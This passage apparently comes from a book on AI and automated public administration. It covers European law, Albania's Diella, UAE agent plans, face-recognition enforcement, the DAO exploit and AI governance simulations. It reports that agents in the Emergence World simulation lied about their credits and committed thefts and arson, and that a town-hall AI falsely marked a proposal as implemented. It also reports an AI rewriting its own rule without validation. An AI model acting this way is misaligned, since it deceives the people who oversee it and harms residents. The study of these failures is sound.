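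A typical permission is the one for broadcasting fees in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which lets the regional broadcaster automate its notices only where it has nothing to weigh up. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that tax and social-benefit offices have more room. They may automate a decision unless something about the case gives reason for an official to handle it. When Baden-Württemberg copied section 35a into state law, the bill before the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg included a safeguard for unusual cases, obliging authorities to consider any relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic procedure would miss.

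In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council approved a law that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, on certain conditions. Authorities must disclose in the decision that an algorithm produced it. If someone appeals to the authority, it can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. Officials must also understand the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail, how it treated their case. From this last requirement the Council concluded that authorities may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation. A learning system is still lawful if officials approve each new version of its rules before it applies them.

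Both limits would have stopped the AI from dropping rotation on the cold night and cutting off the heaviest users instead. The German limit applies because choosing between those two rules is discretion, and the French one applies because the AI had rewritten its own rule without anyone validating it.

### The limits loosened in 2026

*Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that until recently every official decision in Austria needed a human's approval. On 23 September 2026 the lower house of parliament voted to let authorities issue written decisions entirely by machine, using either fixed rules or AI. Commentators expected the upper house's approval to be a formality.

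The Austrian bill's safeguards, listed in APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), require the authority to run test phases, keep checking that the decisions are lawful and be able to intervene at any time. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, promised that only mass decisions, such as those on similar grant applications, would qualify. But the government will choose the eligible subjects by ordinance, and Heute's *KI statt Beamte* reports that the law itself also covers discretionary decisions and penalties. Ministers could therefore widen the list without going back to parliament. The decisions will carry a label but not the name of a responsible person.

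The strongest protection is the right to object. A resident can object within two weeks without giving reasons, which voids the decision retroactively and requires the authority to decide again. In effect, the machine's decision becomes binding only on people who accept it or miss the deadline. The rule is generous for a tax notice, but it would do less for a household whose water the system had already shut off, because voiding the decision would not by itself restore the water. The law also lets authorities pay benefits that nobody has applied for, which APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) compares to Austria's automatic family allowance. Automation is easier to defend there because most people are unlikely to object to receiving money they are owed.

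Bavaria's parliament went further on 2 December 2026 by allowing an AI to decide cases that involve discretion, which previously required an official, according to Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?*. Florian Herrmann, who heads the state chancellery, named grants, procurement, market stalls and simple building permits as sensible first uses. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the law in principle covers every administrative procedure, and the Greens called it a blank cheque. People can still sue, but Abendzeitung's *Richter KI* points out that Bavaria has largely abolished the internal objection that would come before a lawsuit, so a court may be the first place where a human looks at the case. A group of lawyers in the governing party wants to restore the objection for automated decisions.

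The sharpest dispute is about child protection. Herrmann argued that officials already estimate probabilities when they judge whether a child is in danger, and that AI could help them do it faster and perhaps more fairly. BNT's *Алгоритми вместо социални работници* contrasts this with the view of Mario Martini, a law professor in Munich, that child protection law requires a value judgement between conflicting interests. It also quotes Detlef Rüsch, a social worker who once wanted to remove a child from a family. A colleague on the same visit thought the bond with the parents mattered more. The child stayed, and Rüsch now thinks the colleague was right.

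Herrmann has a point about probabilities, and Rüsch's story is a single case in which nobody can know how the alternative would have turned out. But even with a perfect estimate that a child faces a 20 per cent risk of harm, someone has to decide whether that is enough to break up a family, just as someone had to choose the weight for district B. Under the old rule, an official made that decision case by case and could explain it, while under the new one the threshold may be a value in a settings file.

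Germany's federal government wants to relax section 35a too. *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*, in Presse Augsburg, describes a draft under which each authority could decide for itself to automate, without a special law for each use. An official would still handle cases that require complex balancing, cases that seriously affect basic rights, and cases where the applicant gives good reasons for a closer look. The interior ministry expects the whole reform to save €226 million a year at first. At the start of December, the cabinet had not yet approved the draft. Approval was expected the following week, according to *Bürokratieabbau*, a report on the financial site aktiencheck.

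A trial can also become a way around the ordinary rules. In June 2026 Germany's parliament passed a law that lets federal authorities temporarily depart from normal procedure to test new technology. *Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org, objects that authorities need neither evaluate these tests scientifically nor publish records of them. A founder with such permission should have to show when it ends.

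| Rule | What it permits | What it forbids or requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decisions under a contract, with consent or under a law | Other solely automated decisions with serious effects |
| Germany, section 35a | Automation where a legal provision allows it | Any discretion or margin of assessment |
| France, 2018 ruling | Decisions by an algorithm that officials can explain | Sole reliance on rules the system rewrites unsupervised |
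| Austria, September 2026 | Automated written decisions, including discretionary ones | A label, a power to intervene, and an objection that voids the decision |
| Bavaria, December 2026 | Discretionary decisions by AI | Access to the courts |
| German federal draft | Automation at each authority's choice | An official for complex or rights-heavy cases |

### A signature that changes nothing

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to have a person sign off on whatever the machine decides. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar issue in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA refused to reveal the weights, calling them a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied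 information and that the bank made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Without this reading, the woman would have had no one to explain her score, because the bank didn't know the formula and SCHUFA said it had made no decision. The ruling concerns private credit, but the same reasoning applies equally well to a town hall, where producing a list of who gets a flat would itself be a decision if officials nearly always followed it.

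A founder may prefer this arrangement because it needs no new law and keeps a person in place who can refuse. The power to refuse is an advantage as long as that person has the time, knowledge and standing to use it. But decisions can pass to the AI without anyone having approved the change, as officials come to trust its advice too readily (automation bias) and their caseload grows. Incentives can have the same effect, because an official who must explain every departure from the AI's advice but never has to explain following it will learn to follow it.

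### Diella, a minister without powers

Albania is the only country to have given an AI system a seat in its cabinet, at least in name. Diella began in early 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the minister for public procurement and said it would make tenders "100 per cent" free of corruption.

Diella's legal basis was weaker than its title suggested. President Bajram Begaj issued a decree on 12 September appointing Rama as prime minister, and its second article made him responsible for Diella. A separate decree on 15 September appointed the cabinet. The Austrian outlet Kosmo reports that political responsibility stayed with Rama throughout. AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, runs Albania's digital services and reports directly to the prime minister.

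In December 2025, prosecutors for corruption and organised crime placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. They allege that the two steered contracts worth millions of euros to companies close to them, and that competitors were kept away by intimidation. Kosmo also mentions alleged kidnappings. None of this shows that Diella produced a corrupt recommendation. Diella has no relatives to favour, but that offers little protection when the people who write a procurement system's rules and maintain its data have friends and relatives of their own. Denisa Kele, who teaches computing in Tirana, warned that a system built by people under suspicion could become a well-disguised tool for abuse.

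The actor Anila Bisha, who had lent Diella her face and voice, brought another challenge. She sued in February 2026 to have the minister suspended, arguing that her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government called the suit meaningless.

In the most important case, thirty-nine opposition members of parliament argued before the Constitutional Court that the decrees had created a new kind of ministry and given Rama a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any law. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. But it held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

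The court's reasons, as reported in Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026), reconcile these two seemingly contradictory results. The judges considered three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees.

- They can review general rules, but the disputed words affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures.
- They can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the members of parliament were not a party to such a dispute.
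- They can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella does not hold one.

So the decrees survived largely because they have so little legal effect. Diella is a structure the prime minister is responsible for, and its title gives its outputs no legal force. An output could settle a tender only if an official signed it or the procurement platform acted on it automatically. The court didn't examine any tender, so it hasn't ruled on whether an official can sign whatever Diella proposes. In that case, a losing bidder could argue that nobody with the power to award the contract had really decided.

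### Half a government in two years

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years. The purpose, according to WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), was "autonomous execution and decision-making". No elected body had to approve the plan, because the country's rulers are hereditary and its Federal National Council only advises. Half of the council's members are elected by a selected group of voters.

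In May the cabinet chose the first services, in broad categories for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations* reports that it also told each ministry to form a team under its own minister. On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run agents. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes FedAI as managing government processes "with little human intervention". Mira, an assistant that will let people ask for any service in their own words, should open in March 2027.

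None of these announcements lists the decisions that an agent may take alone. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* mentions agents that make decisions with limited supervision, but gives no examples of a permit or payment they can refuse. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first four federal agents, launched in May, cover procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. A tax-auditing agent might only pick out returns for an inspector to read, or it might issue the bill itself. Faisal also mentions an "Agent Control Tower" that AI systems and human reviewers will audit continuously, but doesn't describe what the reviewers can stop.

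The wording has softened since April. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports a November target of moving half of operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI". A service in which an agent fills in a form for an official would meet that target. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at the lender Reem Finance, says that 50 per cent is achievable if AI-assisted services count, but he thinks doubts about trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Another November target, to improve the accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent, needs a definition before anyone can check it. An office that gets 80 per cent of its cases right can't become 90 per cent more accurate, though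 it could cut its errors by 90 per cent and get 98 per cent right.

According to the April announcement, ministers will be judged on how fast they adopt the system, so a minister who insists that officials read each refusal before it goes out will look slow. If the cabinet wants humans to keep the power to say no, it would help to also count and reward justified uses of that power.

Abu Dhabi has the clearest example of what an AI agent already does. The emirate is spending 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) on its digital government by 2027, according to *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026). Since October 2025, its AutoGov service has renewed licences, paid bills and booked routine health appointments for residents who authorise it in advance. Ruba Al Hassan, an official on the programme, describes giving consent once and never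 thinking about her car registration again. Doctors still decide on diagnosis and treatment.

This is a modest delegation, because the resident has asked for the result and the agent mostly approves it on the government's behalf. Difficulties would start with cases that AutoGov's supporters rarely mention, such as when the agent pays an incorrect bill before anyone has read it or refuses a renewal. Al Hassan says that using AutoGov is optional. An assessor can test that by checking how long the same renewal takes without it and whether the service counter is still open.

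### From a camera to a suspended pass

When law or official habit makes a machine's decisions binding, someone still has time to object. Connected systems can remove that time, as when the camera city in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* automatically suspends transit passes. The textbook traces one case in which the city penalises a resident who wasn't there, roughly as follows.

1. A camera records a face, with the time and place.
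2. A recognition model compares the face with a gallery of stored images and gives the best match a score.
3. The enforcement agent looks up the score in a policy table. The score is above the threshold, so the agent treats the match as an identification.
4. A software checkpoint tests whether the agent has permission to act. It can allow the action, deny it or send it to an official. The city has placed this class of action below the level that needs review, so the checkpoint allows it.
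5. The agent sends one instruction to the penalty system and another to the transit system. The first issues a notice and the second suspends the resident's pass. The agent also adds a flag to a police queue.
6. The log records each step. The match itself becomes new data, and the city may train the next model on it.

Every component worked as its designers intended. An investigator would learn from the log which version of the model was used, what the threshold was and, according to the textbook, that nobody had tested the model on people like this resident. But that works only if each component wrote its entry at the time, since nobody can reliably reconstruct the chain afterwards. The last step also means that a wrong match can help train the next model to treat that match as correct.

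Existing law covers this chain unevenly. The textbook scored six sets of AI rules from around the world on how fully they cover each part of such a system, and four scored zero for the part where the agent reasons about what to do. The case would probably be unlawful in the EU. Since February 2025, the AI Act has barred police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because of a live face-recognition match. But most of the Act's duties on human oversight of high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

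A city that controls identity, payment and access can punish people without sending anyone to do it. Since 2013, courts in China have kept a list of people who failed to comply with judgments, and ticketing systems refuse to sell them flights and high-speed rail tickets. By mid-2019 these systems had blocked about 27 million attempts to buy plane tickets. Software enforced the list, though people decided who went on it. An enclosed town, or the operator of the electronic wallets planned for Rafah, could cut people off from far more than flights in the same way.

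Automatic enforcement treats the founder's friends and enemies alike, costs little, and avoids the violence that can follow when a guard confronts someone. It works best with penalties that are easy to reverse. The smart city could have let the agent send the notice but delayed the suspension for a week, so that the resident could reply before losing their transport to work. The delay would have let a few real offenders travel for a few more days. An assessor should therefore list every consequence that the system can impose without human involvement, and how long each takes to undo.

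### A hundred wrong suspensions a day

Suppose the city's cameras make 10 million face comparisons a day and the model wrongly reports a match once in every 100,000. The vendor can truthfully advertise that the model rejects 99.999 per cent of the comparisons it should reject. The city still gets 100 false matches a day, and if each one suspends a pass, 100 people a day lose their passes for something they didn't do.

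Suppose the same cameras also correctly identify 18 offenders a day. The system then suspends 118 passes, and 100 of those suspensions, or about 85 per cent, are mistakes. This share is much higher than the error rate because offenders are rare. Even a tiny error rate, applied to millions of comparisons involving innocent people, produces more wrong matches than there are offenders to find.

A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer people but could miss more offenders. If it cut the false-match rate to one in a million but missed 3 of the 18 offenders, the city would suspend 25 passes a day, 15 of them (60 per cent) correctly. Somebody has to decide whether sparing 90 innocent people is worth missing 3 guilty ones. Most people would probably say yes for fare-dodging but hesitate over a kidnapping, which is a reason to set different thresholds for different offences.

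Each comparison checks one passer-by against one face in the gallery. If the gallery holds 10,000 faces, the 10 million comparisons in the example cover only 1,000 passers-by. At the same error rate, checking each of the city's 12 million residents once a day would produce 1.2 million false matches daily. No city could run such a system, so a real one would need a far lower error rate, a much smaller gallery, or both. If a founder quotes an error rate without the size of the gallery, the city can't estimate how many false matches to expect.

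An average error rate also doesn't show who bears the errors. If the false-match rate for a tenth of the people in the gallery is ten times the rate for everyone else, that tenth will suffer 10 of every 19 wrongful suspensions. The city's overall rate could look acceptable even as people in one neighbourhood learned to avoid the cameras.

At five minutes each, one official could have checked all 118 matches in just under ten hours, so the city in the textbook saved little more than a day's wages by exempting the agent from review. The reviewer would have to do more than glance at the two faces, because the model selects look-alikes. Records of whether the person's pass was in use across town at the same moment would be better evidence, because they don't depend on the face.

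### Contracts that run themselves

Some founders would go further and remove the official. A smart contract is a program that holds money or rights and transfers them when set conditions are met. Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, compared it to a vending machine, which hands over a drink without anyone having to approve the sale. On a blockchain such as Ethereum, thousands of computers run the same program and compare results, so no single operator can secretly change the outcome. The attraction for a new town is that residents could read the rule for dividing water in advance and know that the founder couldn't change it to favour a relative.

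The DAO, an investment fund that existed only as a smart contract, tested whether code could be binding in 2016. It raised about $150 million that spring, and its terms gave the code priority over any description of it. When investors withdrew their share, the contract checked their balance, sent the money, and only then reduced the balance.

On 17 June an attacker exploited that order. Suppose the attacker has a balance of 100 in a pool of 1,000. The contract sends 100, and the arrival of the money triggers the attacker's own program, which starts another withdrawal. The balance is still 100 because the contract hasn't yet reduced it, so the contract sends another 100. After ten payments the pool is empty. The real attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. Reducing the balance before sending the money would have prevented the theft.

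The code had permitted every step the attacker took, so people disagreed about whether this was theft. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in a letter that the money was therefore a legitimate reward. Most of the people who ran Ethereum disagreed, and in July they adopted a new version of the blockchain that moved the money to a contract from which investors could recover it. A minority refused because they believed nobody should rewrite the record, and they kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

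The contract contained no exception, but the people who ran the computers could still make one by agreeing to change the history. Writing rules in code moves discretion to whoever can replace the code, usually with no procedure for using it. Ethereum's dissenters could at least continue on their own version, but in an enclosed town the operator owns the machines, so a resident can't keep living under last week's water contract while the neighbours adopt the new one.

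Smart contracts also depend on information from outside the code. A contract to heat every occupied flat would still have left the old man without heat, because the record listed his flat as empty. Residents could have read every line of the code without finding the error.

Luck helped rescue the DAO's investors. The DAO's rules held the stolen money in a separate fund for several weeks before anyone could withdraw it, and people used those weeks to argue, vote and write new software. The designers hadn't meant the delay as a defence against theft. A town could deliberately make its system wait before doing anything that is hard to reverse, and name the people who can stop it in the meantime.

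## Trying AI government out in simulation

Before giving an AI system control of a city's infrastructure or money, a founder can let it govern simulated residents. Researchers have had AI set taxes in simulations since 2020, and in 2026 a company called Emergence AI left small towns of AI agents to run themselves for fifteen days. Simulated trials are inexpensive and can expose unforeseen faults, but it is much less certain that a good result would hold for people.

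### Residents who adapt

A policy changes how people behave, so a planner can't judge a new policy from how people behaved under the old one. Suppose a resident earns 10 credits an hour and would work 40 hours a week untaxed, but cuts those hours in proportion to the tax rate. At a rate of 20 per cent, the resident works 32 hours, earns 320 credits and pays 64. A planner who assumed the hours would stay at 32 would expect a rate of 100 per cent to raise 320 credits, but it would raise nothing because the resident would stop working. The planner can collect at most 100 credits, at a rate of 50 per cent. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976.

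Two-level learning deals with this by letting both the residents and the planner adapt. At the lower level, simulated residents try different behaviour under the current policy and keep what works best for them. At the upper level, a planner changes the policy, measures how the residents respond, and keeps the changes that raise its objective function. In the example, the planner would end up near 50 per cent without anyone programming in how residents react to tax. Both levels usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score highly. The method is unstable because each side is learning while the other changes. If the planner changes the policy before residents have adjusted to the last change, it learns from behaviour that won't last.

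### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng, Trott and colleagues used two-level learning to design an income tax. The team, based mainly at the software company Salesforce, released a first version in 2020 and published the work in a journal in 2022. In the main simulation, four or ten residents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. More skilled residents earn more per house. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner, which can see residents' trades but not their skill, sets a tax rate for each income bracket. The simulation shares the revenue equally among the residents.

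The team gave the planner one of two goals: equality multiplied by productivity, or the sum of residents' utilities, weighted towards those on low incomes. It compared the results with those under no tax, a version of the American federal schedule, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision and Saez's assumptions hold, the planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula, which is a good check that the method works.

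In the simulated world of wood and stone, the AI planner did better than the Saez formula. With four residents, it scored over 12 per cent higher on equality times productivity and over 8 per cent higher on the weighted total. With ten residents, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent. These are averages over ten runs, and the team had given the formula whichever estimate of residents' responses made it perform best. The formula did worse partly because it treats each resident's response as independent. When the planner raised the rate on the second-highest bracket, only the best builder earned enough to pay it, but the builder then bought less wood and stone, so prices dropped and the poorest residents' incomes fell.

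The residents also found a way to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins and 10 per cent above that. A resident who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total, but one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 50. High earners learned to move their income between years this way whenever rates fell at higher incomes, but not under the American schedule, where rates only rise. Nobody had programmed them to do this. A city that found such a loophole in simulation could close it before real residents used it.

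The simulated residents practised for about a billion steps, starting under almost random taxes so that they would learn to cope with any schedule. No government could treat real people like that. Zheng and colleagues also couldn't intuitively explain the tax schedules the planner chose, one of which had its highest rates in the middle and low rates on either side. A French tax office that used such a schedule might struggle to give the explanations the law requires. The team calls the results "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy", and wants future versions to use real data and produce policies that people can explain.

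### A rule that real people voted for

The AI Economist's simulated residents cared only about their own score. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) modelled their simulated people on recorded human players, then had real people vote on the resulting policy. Most of the team worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

The experiment used an investment game for four players. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number as one another, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent, and a referee then divides the fund among the players. If the referee divides it equally, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 back from it, so everyone is tempted to let the others contribute, although all four would gain if all of them contributed.

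The team trained an AI referee in four steps.

1. People played the game online, producing about 4,000 records.
2. Neural networks learned from these records to contribute and vote as the people had.
3. The AI referee practised on these imitation players, and the training rewarded it for winning their votes.
4. New people tried the referee's rule against rival rules. The team added their games to the records and repeated the process.

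In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and then voted on which to use in a last set of rounds for money. The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of 776 votes against equal shares. It won 60.8 per cent of 740 votes against a rule that gave each player back their own contribution plus growth. The closest rival paid players according to the share of their own coins they put in, so giving 2 coins out of 2 counted as much as giving 10 out of 10. The AI's rule won 54.5 per cent of 1,744 votes against that rival, and the two were about level in the most unequal games.

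Like its closest rival, the winning rule rewarded players for the share of their funds they gave, which helped those who had started with little, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It did not depend on earlier rounds, so the team could draw the whole policy as a chart. The team also trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 63.3 per cent of the people who tried both preferred the AI to the human referees.

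A city policy tested on simulated residents can look excellent and still fail with real people if the simulated residents behave unrealistically. The team trained a second AI referee on players who pursued their own gain perfectly, instead of on imitation humans. In unequal games it learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, which looks like an easy way to win a vote of four. It failed with real people because the richer player soon stopped contributing and the fund shrank for everyone. Overall, 57.2 per cent preferred the rule trained on imitation humans.

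Several of the same researchers later studied a shared resource that could run out. In their 2025 paper, an AI planner gave generously while the pool was full and temporarily gave less to players who kept too much for themselves. The team then wrote a simpler rule based on the planner's behaviour, which worked about as well and which players liked better. In a 2024 project, the Habermas Machine, some of the researchers used language models to draft statements that people with opposing views could accept. Participants preferred these to human mediators' drafts 56 per cent of the time.

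Koster and colleagues reject the idea that their results support "AI government". They see the method as a way to design policies, and elected people would then decide whether to use them. They also warn that a system trained to win majorities could learn to neglect a minority. The simplified rule for the shared resource is the most promising part for a city, because residents could keep it after switching the AI off.

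### Language models as residents

A simulated resident trained from scratch needs a great deal of practice, but a language model can play one from a short description. Three projects from 2025 use language models this way to build simulated economies.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 residents with skills and backgrounds based on American census data. One is a 32-year-old who runs a small technology company and feels that high taxes punish success. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 small enough to fit on one chip plays every resident and the planner that sets their taxes. Residents choose how many hours to work each week, from 0 to 100. The planner can change the rate in each of seven tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points a year.

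The planner did better when it changed taxes less often. It reached 62 per cent of the best achievable welfare when it changed them every 8 steps and 90 per cent when it waited 128 steps, because residents took about 120 steps to settle. In the seven-bracket test, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the American one, while a Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. This makes the comparison with Saez less clear than the paper's abstract suggests when it describes an improvement on his solutions. The team had found that Saez schedule by adjusting the planner's own, so its gain was partly due to the planner.

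Even the 93 per cent figure needs careful interpretation. In that test, residents also judge whether they are satisfied with their taxes, and dissatisfied residents lose some of their utility. Language models set the size of the penalty, and a single tax bracket out of line would halve a resident's utility. The planner could therefore gain a lot by satisfying Llama's simulated entrepreneurs and teachers, whose views may differ from those of real ones.

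Karten and colleagues also let residents elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office and left the third about 25 per cent worse off. With 100 residents, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on who had won. Nobody had written these patterns into the rules, though Llama's training data presumably included a good deal about politics.

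*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households over 120 months. Each month a language model decides how willing each household is to work and how much of its money to spend. Another model acts as the government, which sees every household's income and wealth and sets seven tax rates. It is told to build the society it considers best and given "total freedom" over the rates. The outcome is scored by multiplying equality by productivity. The AI government had no clear advantage in the first 40 months but later scored higher than the Saez tax schedule, the American schedule and no tax. Inflation under the AI government ran at about 8 per cent, and the Saez schedule controlled it better.

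In the same simulation, having no taxes produced the lowest productivity of all the systems, whereas in the AI Economist it always produced the highest. Wang and colleagues used average wealth to measure productivity, which the AI Economist team did not, but a founder could still cite the two studies to support opposite tax policies. An assessor who sees only one simulation should ask whether a second, built by other people, gives a similar result.

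*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three simulations. Language models play up to 1,000 households, firms that make 44 kinds of goods, a central bank and a government over 180 simulated months. The government taxes income and sales, and can save the money or spend it on public buildings or a basic income. The team tested whether the economy looks realistic, and did not try to show that an AI governs it well. Many familiar patterns appeared. For example, richer households spent a smaller share of their income on food, and demand for vehicles responded to price more than demand for food did. When the team replaced physical labour with computing skills halfway through, the gap between the two groups of workers widened.

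The patterns held in three runs with different random starting points, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because language models are trained on textbooks that describe these patterns and may simply be reproducing them. The models also sometimes made absurd decisions, such as changing a price by several orders of magnitude, and the team added simple checks to catch them. That is reasonable in a study of economics, but if the same model were setting real water prices, an assessor would want to know how often the checks were needed. The paper states that the simulation is not calibrated to real data and doesn't predict reality.

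### Ten agents and a town hall

In the tax simulations, an AI controls one policy and the rest of society is kept simple. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a whole town with more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. The weather followed New York's, and the agents could read the news and search the internet. They had over 120 tools for moving, talking, paying, publishing and voting, some of which worked only in certain places.

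Each town had ten agents with jobs such as engineer, conflict mediator and resource strategist. Their energy ran down constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and earned more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. A constitution of five articles required everyone to take part in public life. If 70 per cent agreed, the agents could amend it, create tools, and add or remove residents.

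The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had tools for punching, stealing and setting buildings on fire. The team included these tools to create moral dilemmas. The prompt describes punching or intimidating others as ways to gain influence, but also describes violence as a crime. It instructs the conflict mediator to use "physical confrontations". The number of crimes is therefore weak evidence of how often such models would misbehave in an ordinary job, though it is fair to compare towns that all had the same instructions.

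Five towns ran for fifteen days. Four used a single model each, and the fifth mixed two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. The paper shows total crimes only as a graph, so the totals below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web account of the simulation. The other figures are from the paper.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
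|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | A few proposals, mostly approved | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | Proposals but no votes | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | The most active, around 55% in favour or less | 15 | 12 |

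In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours. The victim hit back, a third agent stole credits, and by the end of the first day five agents had broken the law. All ten were dead within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any laws, but they neglected the actions that would have kept them alive, and all died within a week. Judged on crime alone, their town would have rated almost as highly as Claude's.

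The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping, and the town's approval rate was 98 per cent. The voting system may explain part of this. A proposer's vote counts automatically, so a proposal passes as soon as six others agree. The 332 votes on 58 proposals average just under six each, so most votes probably closed before anyone who disagreed had to say so.

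The same town had no crime but the most confirmed lying. Typically an agent told several others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when the ledger showed it had some left. The table leaves out 11 cases in which agents spread false claims as part of a declared experiment. To find lies, the team had a language model read every action, then checked what it flagged against the ledger and other records. In the mixed town, the team confirmed only 12 of the model's 28 flags. Some of the rest were truthful reports of real thefts and fires, so a city that screened complaints this way could end up treating victims as liars.

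The mixed town also shows how an official record can go wrong. Its agents voted to add a new resident called Lux, wrote a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer. The AI that runs the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never existed.

Some agents behaved differently in the mixed town. Grok agents broke the law in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Claude agents went from none to three offences in 8,168 actions. One agent committed all three, threatening and twice robbing a Gemini agent that had burned down its home. Emergence AI describes this as safe agents adopting coercive tactics from their surroundings. The fall among the Grok agents is large enough to take seriously, but three acts by one agent are weak evidence of a change in character.

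The counts are a little uncertain. The web account reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also puts one agent's fires at 28 in a table and 56 in a description of the case. Neither discrepancy changes the overall findings, but an assessor should ask for the logs, which the team says it has released.

The team ran each set-up several times and says the broad outcome was the same, but the published figures come from one run per town. It also chose cheaper models to save money, and all four companies have released newer ones since. In *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, Angelo (2026) presented the results as a ranking. Akkil and colleagues do not present them that way, and say the companies' best models might have behaved differently.

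### What carries over to a real city

In each of the language-model economies, one or two models simulate the whole population, so the residents may all share the same mistakes, like Sensay Island's ministers. If the model wrongly treats tired parents as willing to do their laundry at three in the morning, every simulated parent will do it. Giving residents different ages and jobs helps only to the extent that the model reflects how age and job affect people. The DeepMind experiments reduced this problem by using data from real players, but those players were deciding about a few pounds in a game that lasted less than half an hour.

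The agents in Emergence World also govern only one another. They make the laws, live under them and die if they run out of energy, whereas an AI that runs a city does not physically suffer from its own decisions. The experiment therefore tests whether AI agents can keep a society of AI agents going, not whether they would treat people well. The team can partly answer this objection, because a city's system will have to deal with agents from other companies, such as those that residents use to apply for housing. The mixed town is better evidence about these interactions than a conventional benchmark, which would miss them by testing each model alone.

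A fifteen-day run is long for an AI test but very short for studying how a town is governed. No one in these simulations ages or has children. The AI Economist represents ten tax years as 1,000 steps, with the same residents throughout. Pipes don't corrode either, so a policy that saves money by putting off repairs would look good in every one of these simulations.

Nobody is harmed in a simulation, which is the main reason to run one, but this also means that much of what people do about a bad government is missing. The simulated residents in The AI Economist can work less or shift their income, but they can't protest, hide coins from the tax office or move away. The tax simulations also have no courts. A real planner would have to deal with all of these responses, and some of them would show that something was wrong.

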